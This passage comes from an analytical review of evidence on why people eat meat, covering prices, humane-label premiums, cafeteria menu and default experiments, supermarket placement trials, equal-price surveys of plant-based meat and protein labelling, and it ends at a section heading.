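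Plant-based meat's small market share helps explain why estimates of how much its price affects meat sales are low. In August 2026, Tonsor projected that plant-based patties would get 2% of grocery choices, while beef, pork and chicken together would get 82%. Suppose that cutting the price of the patties by 10% raised their sales by 20%, and that every extra sale replaced meat. The patties' share would rise to 2.4%, and meat would lose 0.4 of its 82 percentage points, or about 0.5% of its sales. That gives a cross-price elasticity of about 0.05, even though the example assumes a strong response to price and full replacement of meat. The effect could be much larger if plant-based meat had a larger market share, so a small estimate now doesn't show that price would never matter.

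Respondents were willing to pay $8.60 a pound for plant-based patties, more than for pork chops ($8.48) or bacon ($6.96). In this kind of model, a shopper tends to choose the product whose value to her exceeds its price by the most. Someone who would pay up to $8.60 for the patties and $10.54 for beef will buy the beef if both cost $7, and will buy the patties only if they are at least $1.94 cheaper. Perhaps few shoppers face a price gap that large.

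### Paying for the animal's treatment

We can also measure moral concern by asking how much more people would pay for meat from better-treated animals. In Anderson and Barrett's ham experiment, students were willing to pay 78 cents a pound more for ham labelled "humane" than for unlabelled ham, a premium of about 13%, though they found it no more pleasant.

The 78 cents isn't purely a measure of concern for pigs. Students may have thought the humane ham was healthier or of higher quality. They also didn't have to spend the money, and unlike people asked about bacon, they had a reason to overstate what they would pay, because a higher figure made them look kind. Shops could provide a better test by selling both hams side by side. If about half of shoppers valued the humane ham at 78 cents or more above the ordinary one, about half would buy it at that premium. The two hams would still have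 to differ only in how the pigs had lived.

People may also care more about animal welfare than their spending in shops suggests. One shopper's purchase makes almost no difference to how farms treat pigs, so someone who cares a lot about them might reasonably refuse to pay extra and vote for stricter welfare laws instead. A person on a low income may care just as much as a richer one but be unable to afford humane ham.

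The measure also fails for the people who object most. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill pigs for food won't pay 78 cents more for humane ham, because she won't buy ham at all. If researchers average the premiums people would pay, she counts as zero, the same as someone who has never thought about pigs.

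## Convenience, availability and defaults

Someone who says she eats chicken because it is convenient might mean that every sandwich shop sells it, that it cooks in twenty minutes, or that she knows how to cook it. Rethink Priorities similarly divides convenience into availability, functionality (such as cooking time and shelf life) and skill. In experiments, researchers also change where foods are placed and which option is the default, meaning the one a person gets by doing nothing.

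Availability, position, preparation time, cooking experience and defaults can each change what a person eats while her opinion of meat stays the same. If a canteen offers three meat dishes and a lentil soup she dislikes, she will probably eat meat, but she might choose a mushroom pie if one were available. The position of dishes affects which ones she notices and how far she has to walk to reach them. She may cook chicken on a Tuesday because a bean stew takes an hour, then make the stew on a Sunday. If she has never cooked tofu, she will expect to make a poor dinner with it even though she enjoys it in restaurants. And if a wedding caterer serves beef by default, she may eat it because asking for something else is a nuisance or because she doesn't think to ask.

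### More vegetarian dishes on the menu

*Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias* (Garnett, Balmford and colleagues, 2019) covers 94,644 meals that three University of Cambridge colleges sold in 2017. Colleges A and B already varied the number of vegetarian dishes from day to day, and the researchers compared the days. College C ran an experiment for them, switching every two weeks between one and two vegetarian options at lunch. The table shows their estimates of the vegetarian share of sales when a quarter of the dishes were vegetarian and when half were. The last column is a prediction from the choice formula in the first section.

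| Cafeteria | A quarter of dishes vegetarian | Half of dishes vegetarian | Formula's prediction for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 24.1% | 39.0% | 49% |
| College B | 18.4% | 32.9% | 40% |
| College C (experiment) | 19.1% | 26.9% | 41% |

For the prediction, I gave all vegetarian dishes one score and all meat dishes another, and assumed that all diners are alike. Going from one vegetarian dish in four to two in four would then triple the odds of a vegetarian meal, because the ratio of vegetarian to meat dishes rises from 1:3 to 1:1. The observed odds roughly doubled at Colleges A and B and rose by 56% at College C.

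Some diners never eat the vegetarian dish and a few always do, so adding another changes nothing for them, which would explain much of the shortfall. A second vegetarian dish may also take customers mainly from the first. At College C, checkout staff recorded some vegetarian meals as meat, so the true effect there was probably somewhat larger than measured.

A diner with fixed tastes may still choose different meals as the menu changes. Someone who likes mushroom pie best, then chicken curry, then lentil soup will choose the curry over the soup but the pie over the curry. Garnett and colleagues conclude that meal choices are neither fixed nor random, since fixed preferences would produce no change in sales and random choice would make sales follow the menu exactly. But their results show only that not all diners have a fixed preference for meat as such, and don't rule out stable tastes for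 particular dishes.

The researchers also knew how often some of the diners had bought vegetarian meals in an earlier term. In all three colleges, the quarter of them who had bought the fewest responded most strongly to the extra vegetarian dishes. So the diners who ate the most meat there were not the most firmly attached to it, although those who already ate mostly vegetarian meals had less room to change.

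Arrazat (2024) reports that doubling the availability of vegetarian main meals in a university cafeteria multiplied the odds of choosing one by 2.57. Only 6% of the 510 students who answered a questionnaire afterwards had noticed a change in availability. Students' average liking of their meals, measured with 18,342 paper ballots, was 4.09 before the change and 4.13 during it. The ballots asked only about the meals, so students who enjoyed a vegetarian lunch may like meat just as much as before.

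Becker (2026) describes a randomised trial in six English workplace cafeterias that served car-manufacturing and logistics staff. Managers swapped one meat dish a day for a vegetarian one, and the researchers randomised the order in which the cafeterias started. The cafeterias sold 26,170 meals over seven weeks. The odds of a customer buying a vegetarian meal rose by 41%, which would raise a vegetarian share of 20% to about 26%. On days when managers actually made the swap, the odds rose by 63%. The catering company had invited 60 sites, so the six that took part may have been unusually willing.

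Becker also lists ways in which extra vegetarian dishes could work. They make it more likely that the customer's favourite dish is vegetarian, as in the mushroom pie case, and that a vegetarian dish is in a prominent place. They might also suggest that eating vegetarian food is normal there, which could change a customer's opinion after all.

### Position and labels

The order of dishes on a counter can also affect what people choose. *Order of meals at the counter and distance between options* (Garnett, 2020) reports two experiments with 105,143 meal selections in British university cafeterias. Placing the vegetarian dishes first consistently raised their sales when the options were more than 1.5 metres apart. At that distance, diners have to pass up a meal they can see to choose one further along.

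Labels have had less effect. *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices*, a short review, describes studies in which people chose vegetarian meals from imaginary menus more often when one was labelled "dish of the day". The label made no difference in restaurants in four European countries or, in another study, in cafeterias. This may be because people choosing from an imaginary menu give up nothing by picking the dish a researcher seems to favour.

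### Meat-free products in the meat aisle

In a cafeteria, most people buy one main dish, so nearly every extra vegetarian meal replaces a meat meal. A supermarket shopper can buy both, so an extra vegetarian purchase there may not replace meat.

Piernas, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effect of moving meat-free products to the meat aisle*, studied 108 stores of a large UK supermarket chain. In early 2019, 20 of the stores moved 26 meat-free products (burgers, sausages, meatballs and mince) into a new bay in the meat aisle, while the other 88 left theirs where they were. Over 12 weeks, sales of these products rose by 31% in the stores that moved them and 6% in the others. After adjustment for differences between the stores, the move raised sales by 43%. Sales of the equivalent meat products fell by about 6% in the stores that made the move and 5% in the others. This difference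 was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the new bay replaced meat in 16 of the 20 stores.

The sales data don't show whether shoppers bought the extra meat-free products instead of meat or in addition to it. Meat-free sales rose 43%, but the meat versions sold up to 14 times as many packs. Even if every extra meat-free pack had replaced a pack of meat, meat sales would have fallen by only about 3% (43% of one fourteenth). The researchers estimated that meat sales rose 1%, with a margin of error from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, which fits complete replacement about as well as no replacement.

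A fall might also not have shown up because the data left out steaks, joints and frozen meat, which shoppers could have cut back on, or because the supermarket chose stores that stocked more meat than sales justified. Removing some of that meat may not have inconvenienced anyone.

Smaller studies are inconclusive. A nine-store study by Vandenbroele and colleagues, described by Rethink Priorities, found a very small rise in plant-based meat sales and no evidence of an effect on meat sales. In seven Dutch stores, putting all the meat substitutes on the meat shelf unexpectedly lowered their sales, according to Faunalytics' *Placing Meat Substitutes With Meat Can Boost Supermarket Sales*. Perhaps regular buyers couldn't find them. Plant Based News' *Lidl Sees Plant-Based Sales Soar After Placing Products Next To Meat* reports a 7% rise in sales across 70 Dutch stores after a similar move, but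 meat-free sales rose by almost as much in the UK stores that had moved nothing.

*Does promoting plant-based products in Veganuary lead to increased sales* examined a supermarket's promotion during Veganuary, a campaign that encourages people to eat vegan food in January. Sales of plant-based products rose by 57%, then fell to 15% above their earlier level. Meat sales didn't change significantly during the promotion.

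### Vegetarian defaults

*Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a "vegetarian default" in a cafeteria at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The cafeteria put only vegetarian food in its display case. Customers could still buy meat at about the same price, but had to find it on a screen above the counter and ask for it. The cafeteria also moved warm meat snacks to the back, where they were less visible.

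In two weeks of lunches before the change, the cafeteria sold 604 meat items and 641 vegetarian ones. In the two weeks right after it, the cafeteria sold 168 and 1,325. Ten weeks later, the figures were 78 and 1,283, so meat had fallen from 49% to 6% of items sold. A survey found no sign that customers resented the change, but it covered only 227 volunteers, most of them young women. The researchers couldn't match their answers to their purchases.

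There was no second cafeteria for comparison, and the total number of items sold rose by 20% after the change. Some people may have bought two vegetarian items instead of one with meat, and people who most wanted meat may have gone elsewhere.

The change also isn't quite a default, because cafeteria customers still had to choose a meal. The cafeteria changed what people could see and what they had to ask for, so the result partly reflects position, attention and effort. Some customers may not have realised that they could still buy meat. A caterer who serves a vegetarian meal unless guests request meat in advance provides a purer test of defaults.

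Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 78 nudges, which change how a canteen or restaurant presents food without removing any options. Changing the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, and no other type of nudge had a significant effect. But only 12 of the 78 nudges changed the default, so that average comes from few trials.

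Changing the range or composition of the options was one of the types with no significant effect, which seems to contradict the cafeteria studies. But Faunalytics's example of this type is putting the meat-free dish at the top of the menu. Averaging such changes with the addition of dishes could easily hide the effect of adding dishes.

Portion size is also a default, since most people eat roughly what is on the plate. *Restructuring physical micro-environments to reduce the demand for meat*, a 2018 review, covers two randomised trials in which smaller servings of meat led people to eat less of it. In the laboratory trial, people ate less when researchers cut a 281-gram serving by 13.5% or 33.5%, but the larger cut did not reduce intake any more than the smaller one.

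### Effort and cooking skill

Few studies isolate the effect of cooking effort, which matters most at home. The 2025 meta-analysis found no trials of nudges that change the effort an option takes. The 2018 review includes a six-week programme of plant-based cooking demonstrations, which Garnett and colleagues say was followed by a 54% fall in participants' spending on meat. The participants were food pantry clients, who may have welcomed a cheaper way to cook. The programme also included educational and motivational parts, and the researchers only compared participants' spending before and after, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from learning to cook.

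### Could publication bias explain the large effects?

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals publish striking results and not the others. Suppose a menu change raises vegetarian sales by 5 percentage points, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of 5 points. Only trials that happen to find a rise of about 10 points or more will be statistically significant. If only those are published, the average published effect will be about 12 points, more than twice the true effect.

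I found no formal test for publication bias in trials of vegetarian defaults or availability, and 12 default nudges would be too few for a sensitive one. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, provides the closest evidence. It pooled 41 randomised studies that had enough participants and measured what they ate at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. Adding 22 studies that narrowly failed these criteria raised it to 0.2, so weaker designs seem to produce larger effects.

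That isn't quite publication bias, because the weaker studies were public too. Of the 112 interventions in the main analysis, 95 had no statistically significant effect according to their own papers, so null results do get published in this field. The 0.07 is also weak evidence about menus and defaults, because most of the 41 studies tried to persuade people with arguments, and only two papers on the presentation of food qualified. Many others didn't qualify because they measured hypothetical choices or a single meal.

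Some of the studies above are less open to the problem. Piernas and colleagues published their analysis plan before they had the data, and their main result, on meat sales, was null. Becker's trial was also preregistered. I would trust the finding that adding vegetarian dishes shifts sales by about 5 to 15 points more than I would trust the 54% average for defaults.

### What people eat at the next meal

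People who eat a vegetarian lunch may compensate by eating more meat at dinner. Garnett and colleagues checked for this at College C, where the dinner menu didn't change and 71% of lunchtime customers also ate dinner. In the weeks with more vegetarian lunches, these customers were about 5% less likely to choose a vegetarian dinner, with a margin of error from 20% less likely to 14% more likely. Even a 20% fall would cancel only about half of the gain at lunch if people ate vegetarian food equally often at both meals, so diners didn't undo the whole change, though they might have undone part of it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they couldn't see what people ate elsewhere.

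People can also avoid the change by eating elsewhere. College B sold about 138 meals per sitting when a quarter of the dishes were vegetarian and 128 when half were. Meat meals fell from about 113 to 86, a drop of 27. If all ten missing diners ate meat elsewhere, the actual drop was only 17. Total sales barely changed at Colleges A and C. Students may also have switched dining halls in the university trial of plant-based beef that the next section describes.

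Whether diners make up for a missed portion of meat at later meals also bears on what they want. We would expect someone who wanted a certain amount of meat each week to do so, while someone who doesn't may simply have wanted a good lunch.

### The meals of people trying to cut down

*Paths that lead astray* (Laffan, Lades and Delaney, 2023) studied 633 UK residents who said they would definitely or probably eat less meat over the next four weeks, whereas the cafeteria studies include everyone who came to eat. On one or two later days, participants described what they had eaten at each meal the day before, where and with whom, for a total of 2,777 meals.

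They wanted meat at 33% of the meals and ate it at 27%. They regretted eating it at 12.5% of the meals, nearly half of those at which they ate it. A later section covers whether that regret is evidence about their values.

Participants were more likely to want, eat and regret eating meat at dinner than at breakfast, in cafés and restaurants than at home, and at meals outside their routine. At a friend's or relative's home, they were more likely to want and eat meat, but not to regret it. They also wanted, ate and regretted meat more with a partner, friends or extended family than alone, but these differences disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for whether the other people were eating meat.

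Having someone else choose the food also made all three more likely. This is close to a pure default, because participants eat meat without choosing it. But someone else chose the food at only 8% of meals, so this can't explain most of the meat participants ate.

Surprisingly, participants were less likely to want or eat meat the more important they said convenience had been to the meal. But they were asked how much convenience mattered, not whether meat was the easy option, and someone who values convenience may choose a meatless food such as toast. Breakfast may explain some of the result, since it is often quick and rarely contains meat, and the researchers didn't control for the type of meal in this analysis.

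The results also suggest that habit may not be the main obstacle. People slipped when eating out, in company, and when they rated taste and craving as important, whereas habit should have made them slip most at routine meals. Laffan and colleagues conclude that meals eaten for pleasure are the greater risk. People who have already decided to cut down may have changed their routines first, leaving special occasions as the hard part.

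### What sensitivity to presentation shows

If people stop buying a ham sandwich because they have to ask for it, they can't have wanted it much more than the cheese one in front of them. Asking takes a few seconds and may be embarrassing. At Radboud, meat sales fell by 72% as soon as the display changed, so for many purchases the preference for meat was probably too weak to outweigh that inconvenience. This reasoning applies only to customers who knew they could ask.

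The Cambridge figures allow a rough estimate of the average preference. When half the dishes are vegetarian, any remaining lead for meat in the formula comes from higher scores. The gap in scores (times b) is then 0.4 at College A, 0.7 at College B and 1.0 at College C, compared with 2.2 for the shopper who buys chicken nine times out of ten. These averages don't show how preferences vary among diners. College C's 27% vegetarian share could come from diners who all lean mildly towards meat, or equally from a group where 46% always eat meat and the rest don't care which they get.

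It's also a preference between particular dishes on a particular day. Someone who is happy to have the mushroom pie at lunch might still refuse to give up meat for a month.

Large effects of presentation therefore point to weak preferences. The supermarket results, in which shoppers kept buying meat with meat-free versions beside it, are much less reliable evidence that preferences are strong. A shopper who takes her usual pack without looking will ignore the new bay however little she cares about meat, and one who finds meat-free mince too expensive will ignore it for a reason unrelated to taste. The UK study also couldn't have detected complete replacement.

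Large effects don't show that people secretly prefer vegetarian food either. If a customer takes whatever sandwich is in the display case, whether ham or cheese, her choice is little evidence of which she likes better. At College A, a quarter of the meals sold were vegetarian on one kind of menu and almost two fifths on another, so its sales figures partly reflect what the kitchen decided to cook.

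## What people choose when price, taste and convenience are equal

Most canteen and supermarket trials change one driver at a time. Researchers could instead offer a meat-free product that matches meat on price, taste and convenience, and see whether people still choose meat.

Some advocates of plant-based meat (products made from plants to resemble meat) have predicted that most people would switch to it if it matched meat on price, taste and convenience. This is called the price-taste-convenience hypothesis. Its supporters expect plant-based meat to replace meat as cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, a change that didn't require drivers to care about horses. Jacob Peacock tested the hypothesis against published studies in a 2023 Rethink Priorities review.

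The hypothesis rests on the premise that price, taste and convenience largely decide what people eat. A non-profit organisation popularised this premise in a 2020 report that relied on three US surveys. In all three, respondents ranked taste first and nutrition or healthfulness above convenience, so even these surveys suggest that the premise leaves out health.

If people choose on price, taste and convenience alone, a shopper has no reason to prefer chicken to meat-free pieces that match it on all three. The choice formula from the first section gives two options with equal scores a 50% chance each, so most buyers would choose the plant-based option only if something else, such as a little concern for animals, favoured it. If far fewer than half choose it, something other than price, taste and convenience favours meat by enough to outweigh any moral concern people have.

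That result wouldn't show that moral attitudes matter more than the drivers, because people don't choose beef out of concern for cattle. It also wouldn't be evidence against habit as a driver, because someone who has bought chicken for years has no habit of buying the meat-free pieces, even if they are just as good.

### Surveys at equal prices

Most of the evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, in which people pick repeatedly among products while the researcher varies the prices. Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2019), in *Consumer Preferences for Farm-Raised Meat, Lab-Grown Meat, and Plant-Based Meat Alternatives*, asked 1,830 US food shoppers to choose among a beef burger, two plant-based burgers and a cultivated meat burger. Each person chose nine times, at prices between $2.99 and $10.49 a pound, and could also buy nothing.

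The researchers then estimated what people would choose if every burger cost $5 a pound. Of those who would buy a burger, 72% would choose beef. When the burgers carried brand names, such as Beyond Meat and Certified Angus Beef, beef's share rose to 80%. Brand names don't change the price or cooking time, so they must have changed what people expected of the burgers or how much they trusted them. Beef kept a majority even when the researchers halved the price of the alternatives.

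In *If you build it, will they eat it?*, Slade (2018) tried to equalise taste by telling Canadian respondents that all the burgers tasted the same. At equal prices, an estimated 65% would buy beef, 21% plant-based and 11% cultivated meat. Rethink Priorities gives 70% for beef and 25% for plant-based, presumably when the cultivated burger is not an option.

Only 8% of Slade's respondents believed that the burgers would all taste the same. They hadn't tasted any of them, and sellers claim that a product "tastes just like meat" whether or not it does. Slade considers this disbelief partly realistic, since many shoppers might not believe that a plant-based burger tasted as good as beef even if it did. Some of the other 92% may have doubted only the cultivated burger, not the plant-based one. But Slade equalised what people were told about taste without equalising the expectations that guide their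 purchases.

Rethink Priorities also covers three other surveys:

- Tonsor and colleagues offered US grocery shoppers a beef burger or a Beyond Meat burger and made no claim about taste.
- Carlsson and colleagues told Swedish hamburger eaters that the plant-based burger was "very meat-like" in texture, colour and taste.
- Miller reported a June 2020 survey of 27,000 meat eaters in 27 countries, who chose between "real meat from animals" and "meat-like alternatives made from plants".

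The table shows the share choosing something other than conventional meat at equal prices.

| Study | Respondents | What they were told about taste | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Loo and colleagues | US food shoppers | Nothing | 19%, including cultivated meat |
| Van Loo and colleagues, with added information | US food shoppers | Plant-based burger mimics meat | 27%, including cultivated meat |
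| Slade | Canadians | All burgers taste the same | 25% |
| Tonsor and colleagues | US grocery shoppers | Nothing | 22% of those who would buy a burger |
| Carlsson and colleagues | Swedish hamburger eaters | Very meat-like | 11% |
| Miller | Meat eaters in 27 countries | Both taste equally good | 41% |

The 19% figure comes from Rethink Priorities and probably refers to the version with brand names, in which 20% of buyers chose an alternative. That would be about 18% of all respondents if a tenth bought nothing. Without brand names, 28% of buyers chose an alternative.

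Miller's figure is the highest, and in Mexico and Vietnam almost two thirds preferred the plant-based option. Several features of the survey probably raised the figure. Respondents were told to assume that both foods were equally nutritious, which removes a common objection to plant-based meat. Earlier questions about the environment may have made the plant-based answer look like the right one. People also had to pick one of two broad categories, without seeing a product or being able to choose neither. In Sweden, 45% preferred the plant-based option in Miller's survey, compared with 11% in Carlsson's. Both surveys covered Swedes who eat meat, so a gap that large suggests that neither number is a precise measure of how many would switch.

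Surveys of this kind also tend to overstate how often people choose meat-free food. In one comparison that Rethink Priorities cites, 59% of hypothetical meal choices were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. And the shares don't show how much meat people would stop buying, because someone who picks the plant-based burger might otherwise have ordered a salad.

Even so, every estimate in the table is below half. *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives* (Jahn, Guhl and Erhard, 2024) similarly found that people value meat considerably more than plant-based meat, though demand for plant-based products was sizeable and lower prices could help them sell more.

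### Two Dutch dinners

For *Preferences for Meat and Meat Alternatives in Different Meal Scenarios* (2026), Biesbroek, Klockenbusch and colleagues asked 272 Dutch adults in January 2022 to imagine shopping for a pasta dish and for a traditional dinner of potatoes, meat and vegetables. For each dinner, participants chose ten times between meat, a meat replacer and legumes. The price and the labels for health, sustainability, protein, and regional and organic production varied between choices.

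For the pasta dish, with price and labels equal, the meat replacer scored 0.51 below meat and legumes scored 0.91 below. Under the choice formula, these scores mean people would choose meat about 50% of the time, the replacer 30% and legumes 20%. The replacer would have to be about €1.10 cheaper than meat to be equally attractive.

Meat did less well here than in most of the burger surveys, probably in part because of who took part. Biesbroek and colleagues included only people who had eaten meat, replacers and legumes in the previous three months, which excluded vegetarians and the many meat eaters who never buy a replacer. Participants also couldn't choose to buy nothing. Taste wasn't equal, because the labels didn't mention it and 78% of participants ranked meat as the tastiest of the three, so some of the 0.51 must reflect taste.

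Preferences also varied widely around these averages. For the pasta dish, the researchers estimated that 37% of participants would pay €1.90 more for a replacer than for meat, while another 27% would want the replacer to be €2.87 cheaper. For the potato dinner, 30% would want it to be €4.35 cheaper, which is more than the highest price in the survey (€2.99). Taken literally, this means they would have paid €2.99 for meat rather than accept a free replacer, so equal prices would make little difference to them.

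Health labels affected choices more than whether the dish contained meat or a replacer. For the pasta dish, a green health label instead of a red one was worth 1.17 points, more than twice the replacer's disadvantage. A replacer with a green label would beat meat with a red one about two times in three, so the researchers' conclusion that information alone won't shift people away from meat seems too strong. They based it on meat keeping its lead when every label was equal.

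### A dining hall in Los Angeles

The strongest evidence about real meals comes from a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles, that added plant-based ground beef from Impossible Foods to its menu (Malan et al., 2022). Price was equal because nearly all students paid for the whole term in advance, and convenience was equal because staff prepared all the food. Taste was probably close to equal. Of 96 students who had tried the product and answered a survey, 86% at least somewhat agreed that it was delicious, and 71% ate it more than once. But these students had chosen to try it, and the hall served its real beef as cubed steak or shredded beef, so they couldn't compare it with real ground beef.

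On Thursdays the hall served burritos. Before the change, 15% of them were vegetable burritos. In the ten weeks after it, 26% contained plant-based beef, 7% vegetables and 67% steak. Some of the plant-based beef therefore replaced vegetables, and steak's share fell by about 19 percentage points rather than 26.

The effect on the whole menu was smaller. Plant-based beef made up 11.4% of the hall's entrées. If every one had replaced a beef dish, beef's share would have fallen by 11.4 percentage points. Rethink Priorities estimated the actual change in several ways, using two other dining halls as controls.

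| Comparison | Change in beef's share of entrées (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same hall, before and after | −3.3 |
| Compared with the hall next door | −4.0 |
| Compared with a hall further away | −2.1 |
| Compared with both halls | −3.2 |
| All three halls combined, before and after | −0.3 |

Each comparison with another hall subtracts the change there from the change in the trial hall, which is meant to remove the effect of anything common to all the halls, such as the time of year. Beef's share fell by 3.3 points in the trial hall and rose by 0.7 points next door, a difference of 4.0 points.

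The method works only if the trial doesn't cause students to switch halls, and some seem to have switched. The trial hall served 16,529 more meals than before, while the hall next door served 12,432 fewer and the other 8,775 fewer. Suppose two halls each serve 1,000 meals, 300 of them beef. If 40 beef eaters move from the first hall to the second and 40 bean eaters move the other way, beef's share falls to 26% in the first and rises to 34% in the second. The comparison would show an 8-point fall in beef eating although nobody had changed their diet.

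Combining all three halls removes this problem, and the estimated fall in beef shrinks to 0.3 points. But the combined figure includes halls that never served the product. Plant-based beef made up 11.4% of entrées in the trial hall and about 5% across all three, so a real fall of 3.3 points in the trial hall would appear as only about 1.4 points overall, which is still larger than the estimate. The combined comparison also has no control group, so something else could have changed students' appetite for beef at the same time.

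Counting only beef entrées may also understate how much meat the plant-based beef replaced. Across the three halls, plant-based beef gained 5.0 points, while other vegetarian dishes lost 2.6 and beef lost 0.3. The remaining 2.1 points must have come from other dishes, presumably chicken, pork or fish.

The trial did not assign dining halls at random, and the university also ran an advertising campaign, taught students about the environment and put low-carbon labels on the menu. Any of these could have reduced beef eating without the new product. The trial is still fairly good evidence that about a quarter of students choose plant-based beef in a burrito, and most choose steak, when neither takes extra money or effort. It is much weaker evidence about how much meat plant-based beef replaces.

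### Peacock's conclusion and the replies to it

The preprint of Peacock's review called both the hypothesis and its premise "likely false" and said that most current consumers would go on eating mainly meat even if plant-based meat were competitive. *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Analogues*, the revised version published in *Appetite* in 2026, has a more cautious abstract. It reports no support for the hypothesis given consumers' current preferences, and adds that plant-based meat may still have important potential for reducing meat eating. Peacock says the overall conclusion hasn't changed. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because no study in the review compared products known to be equal.

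Some people who work on alternatives to meat replied that hardly anyone had held the hypothesis in this form. They think matching meat on price and taste is necessary but not sufficient for large sales, and that products also need to be familiar and well marketed. However, Rethink Priorities quotes an advocate who said that plant-based meat could compete on the three factors and "just remove animals from the equation altogether". One of Peacock's colleagues there also argued that "necessary but not sufficient" is uninformative unless people specify how much of the shift equality would produce. Someone who thinks it would produce 90% of the shift nearly agrees with the strong hypothesis, while someone who thinks it would produce 5% doesn't.

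Whether advocates believed the strong hypothesis matters for judging their strategy, but it doesn't change what the studies imply about meat eating. If price, taste and convenience explain why people buy meat, the hypothesis should be roughly true. All the surveys above fit the weaker claims that plant-based meat won't sell widely unless it is competitive, and that it would sell much better if it were.

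Critics also objected that no one had tested what people choose when price, taste and convenience are all equal. Peacock's review used sales figures showing that the Impossible Burger made up about 15% of burger sales at a sample of Burger King restaurants and about 20% at the chain Umami Burger. The critics pointed out that Burger King charged $5.99 for the Impossible Whopper and $4.19 for the ordinary one, a 43% premium, and that the premium at Umami Burger was similar. Ikea's plant-based hot dogs cost the same as its meat ones or less, and made up about 8% of hot dog sales, but the critics doubted that they tasted as good.

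At UCLA, more than half of the surveyed students never tried the plant-based beef, and only 11% of those who hadn't tried it expected it to be delicious. Blind tastings also suggest that few products match meat. Reinstein's *Plant-based meat alternatives*, a working note written with AI assistance and not peer-reviewed, reports that only 20 of 122 plant-based products in a large 2025 tasting were rated as good as or better than their meat equivalents by at least half of tasters.

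Peacock thinks the existing figures are more likely too high than too low. Restaurants that sell plant-based meat probably have customers who like it, and some people buy a new product once out of curiosity. In the weeks after the Impossible Burger's launch at Burger King, its daily sales per restaurant fell from 30 to 20 in one group of restaurants and from 32 to 28 in another. But the figures could be too low if people need to try a product several times before they trust it or know how to cook it.

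The objection about equality is correct, but if researchers conclude that the taste wasn't equal whenever people choose meat, no result could count against the hypothesis. To test it, they would have to measure taste separately, for example by having people eat both products for several weeks and then rate them, and offer the choice only to those who rated them equally. If most of these people still bought meat when the prices were the same, taste could not be the reason.

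### What people believe about protein

Some people may choose meat because they think a meat-free diet wouldn't give them enough protein. Macdonald (2025), in *Reducing meat consumption with consumer insights and the nudge by proxy*, asked 1,500 UK students who ate meat to explain in their own words why they wouldn't stop. "Protein" appeared 800 times, "taste" or "tastes" 441 times, and "cost" or "expensive" 202 times. A student could use the same word more than once, so these counts don't show how many students gave each reason. But "protein" also ranked first among the 500 students who had to answer in three words or fewer.

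Macdonald then ran two experiments, each with 1,500 students, again all meat eaters. Each student saw two products from the British bakery chain Greggs, one with meat and one vegan, and said which they would buy. The first experiment used sausage rolls, which cost the same and look much alike. Some students saw only the names and prices, some also saw carbon footprints, and others also saw protein content. The second experiment used sausage breakfast rolls, and the menu was plain, labelled with protein, or labelled with both protein and fat.

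| Menu | Chose vegan sausage roll | Chose vegan breakfast roll |
|---|---|---|
| Names and prices only | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| With carbon footprint | 25.0% | not tested |
| With protein | 36.8% | 52.2% |
| With protein and fat | not tested | 50.8% |

The first row is another equal-price test, at least for the sausage rolls, and its result of about 20% is close to those of the burger surveys. In the formula's terms, the protein label cut meat's lead from about 1.4 points to 0.5 in the first experiment, and from 1.3 to slightly below zero in the second. Much of these students' preference for meat at equal prices therefore disappeared when they saw how much protein the vegan product contained.

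The students may not have been correcting a false belief, though. Listing only protein besides name and price also suggests choosing by protein, so students who had never thought about protein before might have picked the higher number. The carbon label is a partial check, because it also favoured the vegan roll but changed fewer people's choices. Macdonald reports that its effect was not significant among men or women separately, but combining them gives a 5.6-point difference, which would be fairly unlikely by chance.

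The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were all students aged 18 to 25, among whom Macdonald suggests protein may be unusually fashionable. According to Foodservice Footprint's *‘Protein’ is the power phrase to push plants*, Macdonald also accepts that the experiments benefited from using sausages, which are often high in fat. A protein label would presumably help a vegan product less if the alternative were chicken breast.

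The price-taste-convenience hypothesis leaves out protein, but someone who buys chicken for protein is judging that it is good for her. If she believes that the meat-free pieces contain too little, equal price, taste and convenience won't change her mind, but accurate information might. Miller's figure could be high partly because respondents were told to assume equal nutrition.

### What else could favour meat

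Protein probably doesn't fully explain the preference for meat. With a label, 63% of students still chose the meat sausage roll, and Van Loo's and Slade's respondents may have had other reasons for preferring beef.

Habit could be one influence on these choices, but it should matter less in an online survey about burgers than in a shop, because the survey has no familiar shelf to prompt the usual purchase. People who have eaten beef for years may still pick it in a survey because they know what they will get. This preference for the familiar can grow out of habit but doesn't need a cue. Students at UCLA chose in a familiar dining hall, so cues could have influenced them more.

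Distrust would explain why so few people believed Slade's claim about taste, and perhaps why brand names helped beef. Slade also found that willingness to buy plant-based and cultivated burgers was linked to people's views of other food technologies. Someone who thinks plant-based meat is unnatural or heavily processed might refuse it however good it tasted. That refusal would reflect a judgment about the food rather than a moral attitude to animals.

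For other people, meat may be part of who they are or what they think a dinner should be. Biesbroek and colleagues suggest that meat defines a traditional Dutch dinner, whereas a pasta dish is easier to change. Macdonald raises the possibility that students who mentioned protein were really expressing an idea of masculinity. The label had nearly the same effect on women and men in the second experiment, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

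Finally, some buyers may think that eating meat from an animal is good in itself, perhaps because they want to support farmers or keep up a family tradition. A plant-based product couldn't match meat for them, even with the same flavour, price and protein, because they care where the food came from. None of the equal-price studies included a direct question about this, so they can't show how many buyers think this way.

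## When moral reasons change what people eat

Surveys that link people's views about animals to their diets can't show that the views affect the diets, because eating meat can also change people's views. A better test is to give some people moral reasons to eat less meat, give similar people none, and compare what the two groups buy afterwards.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

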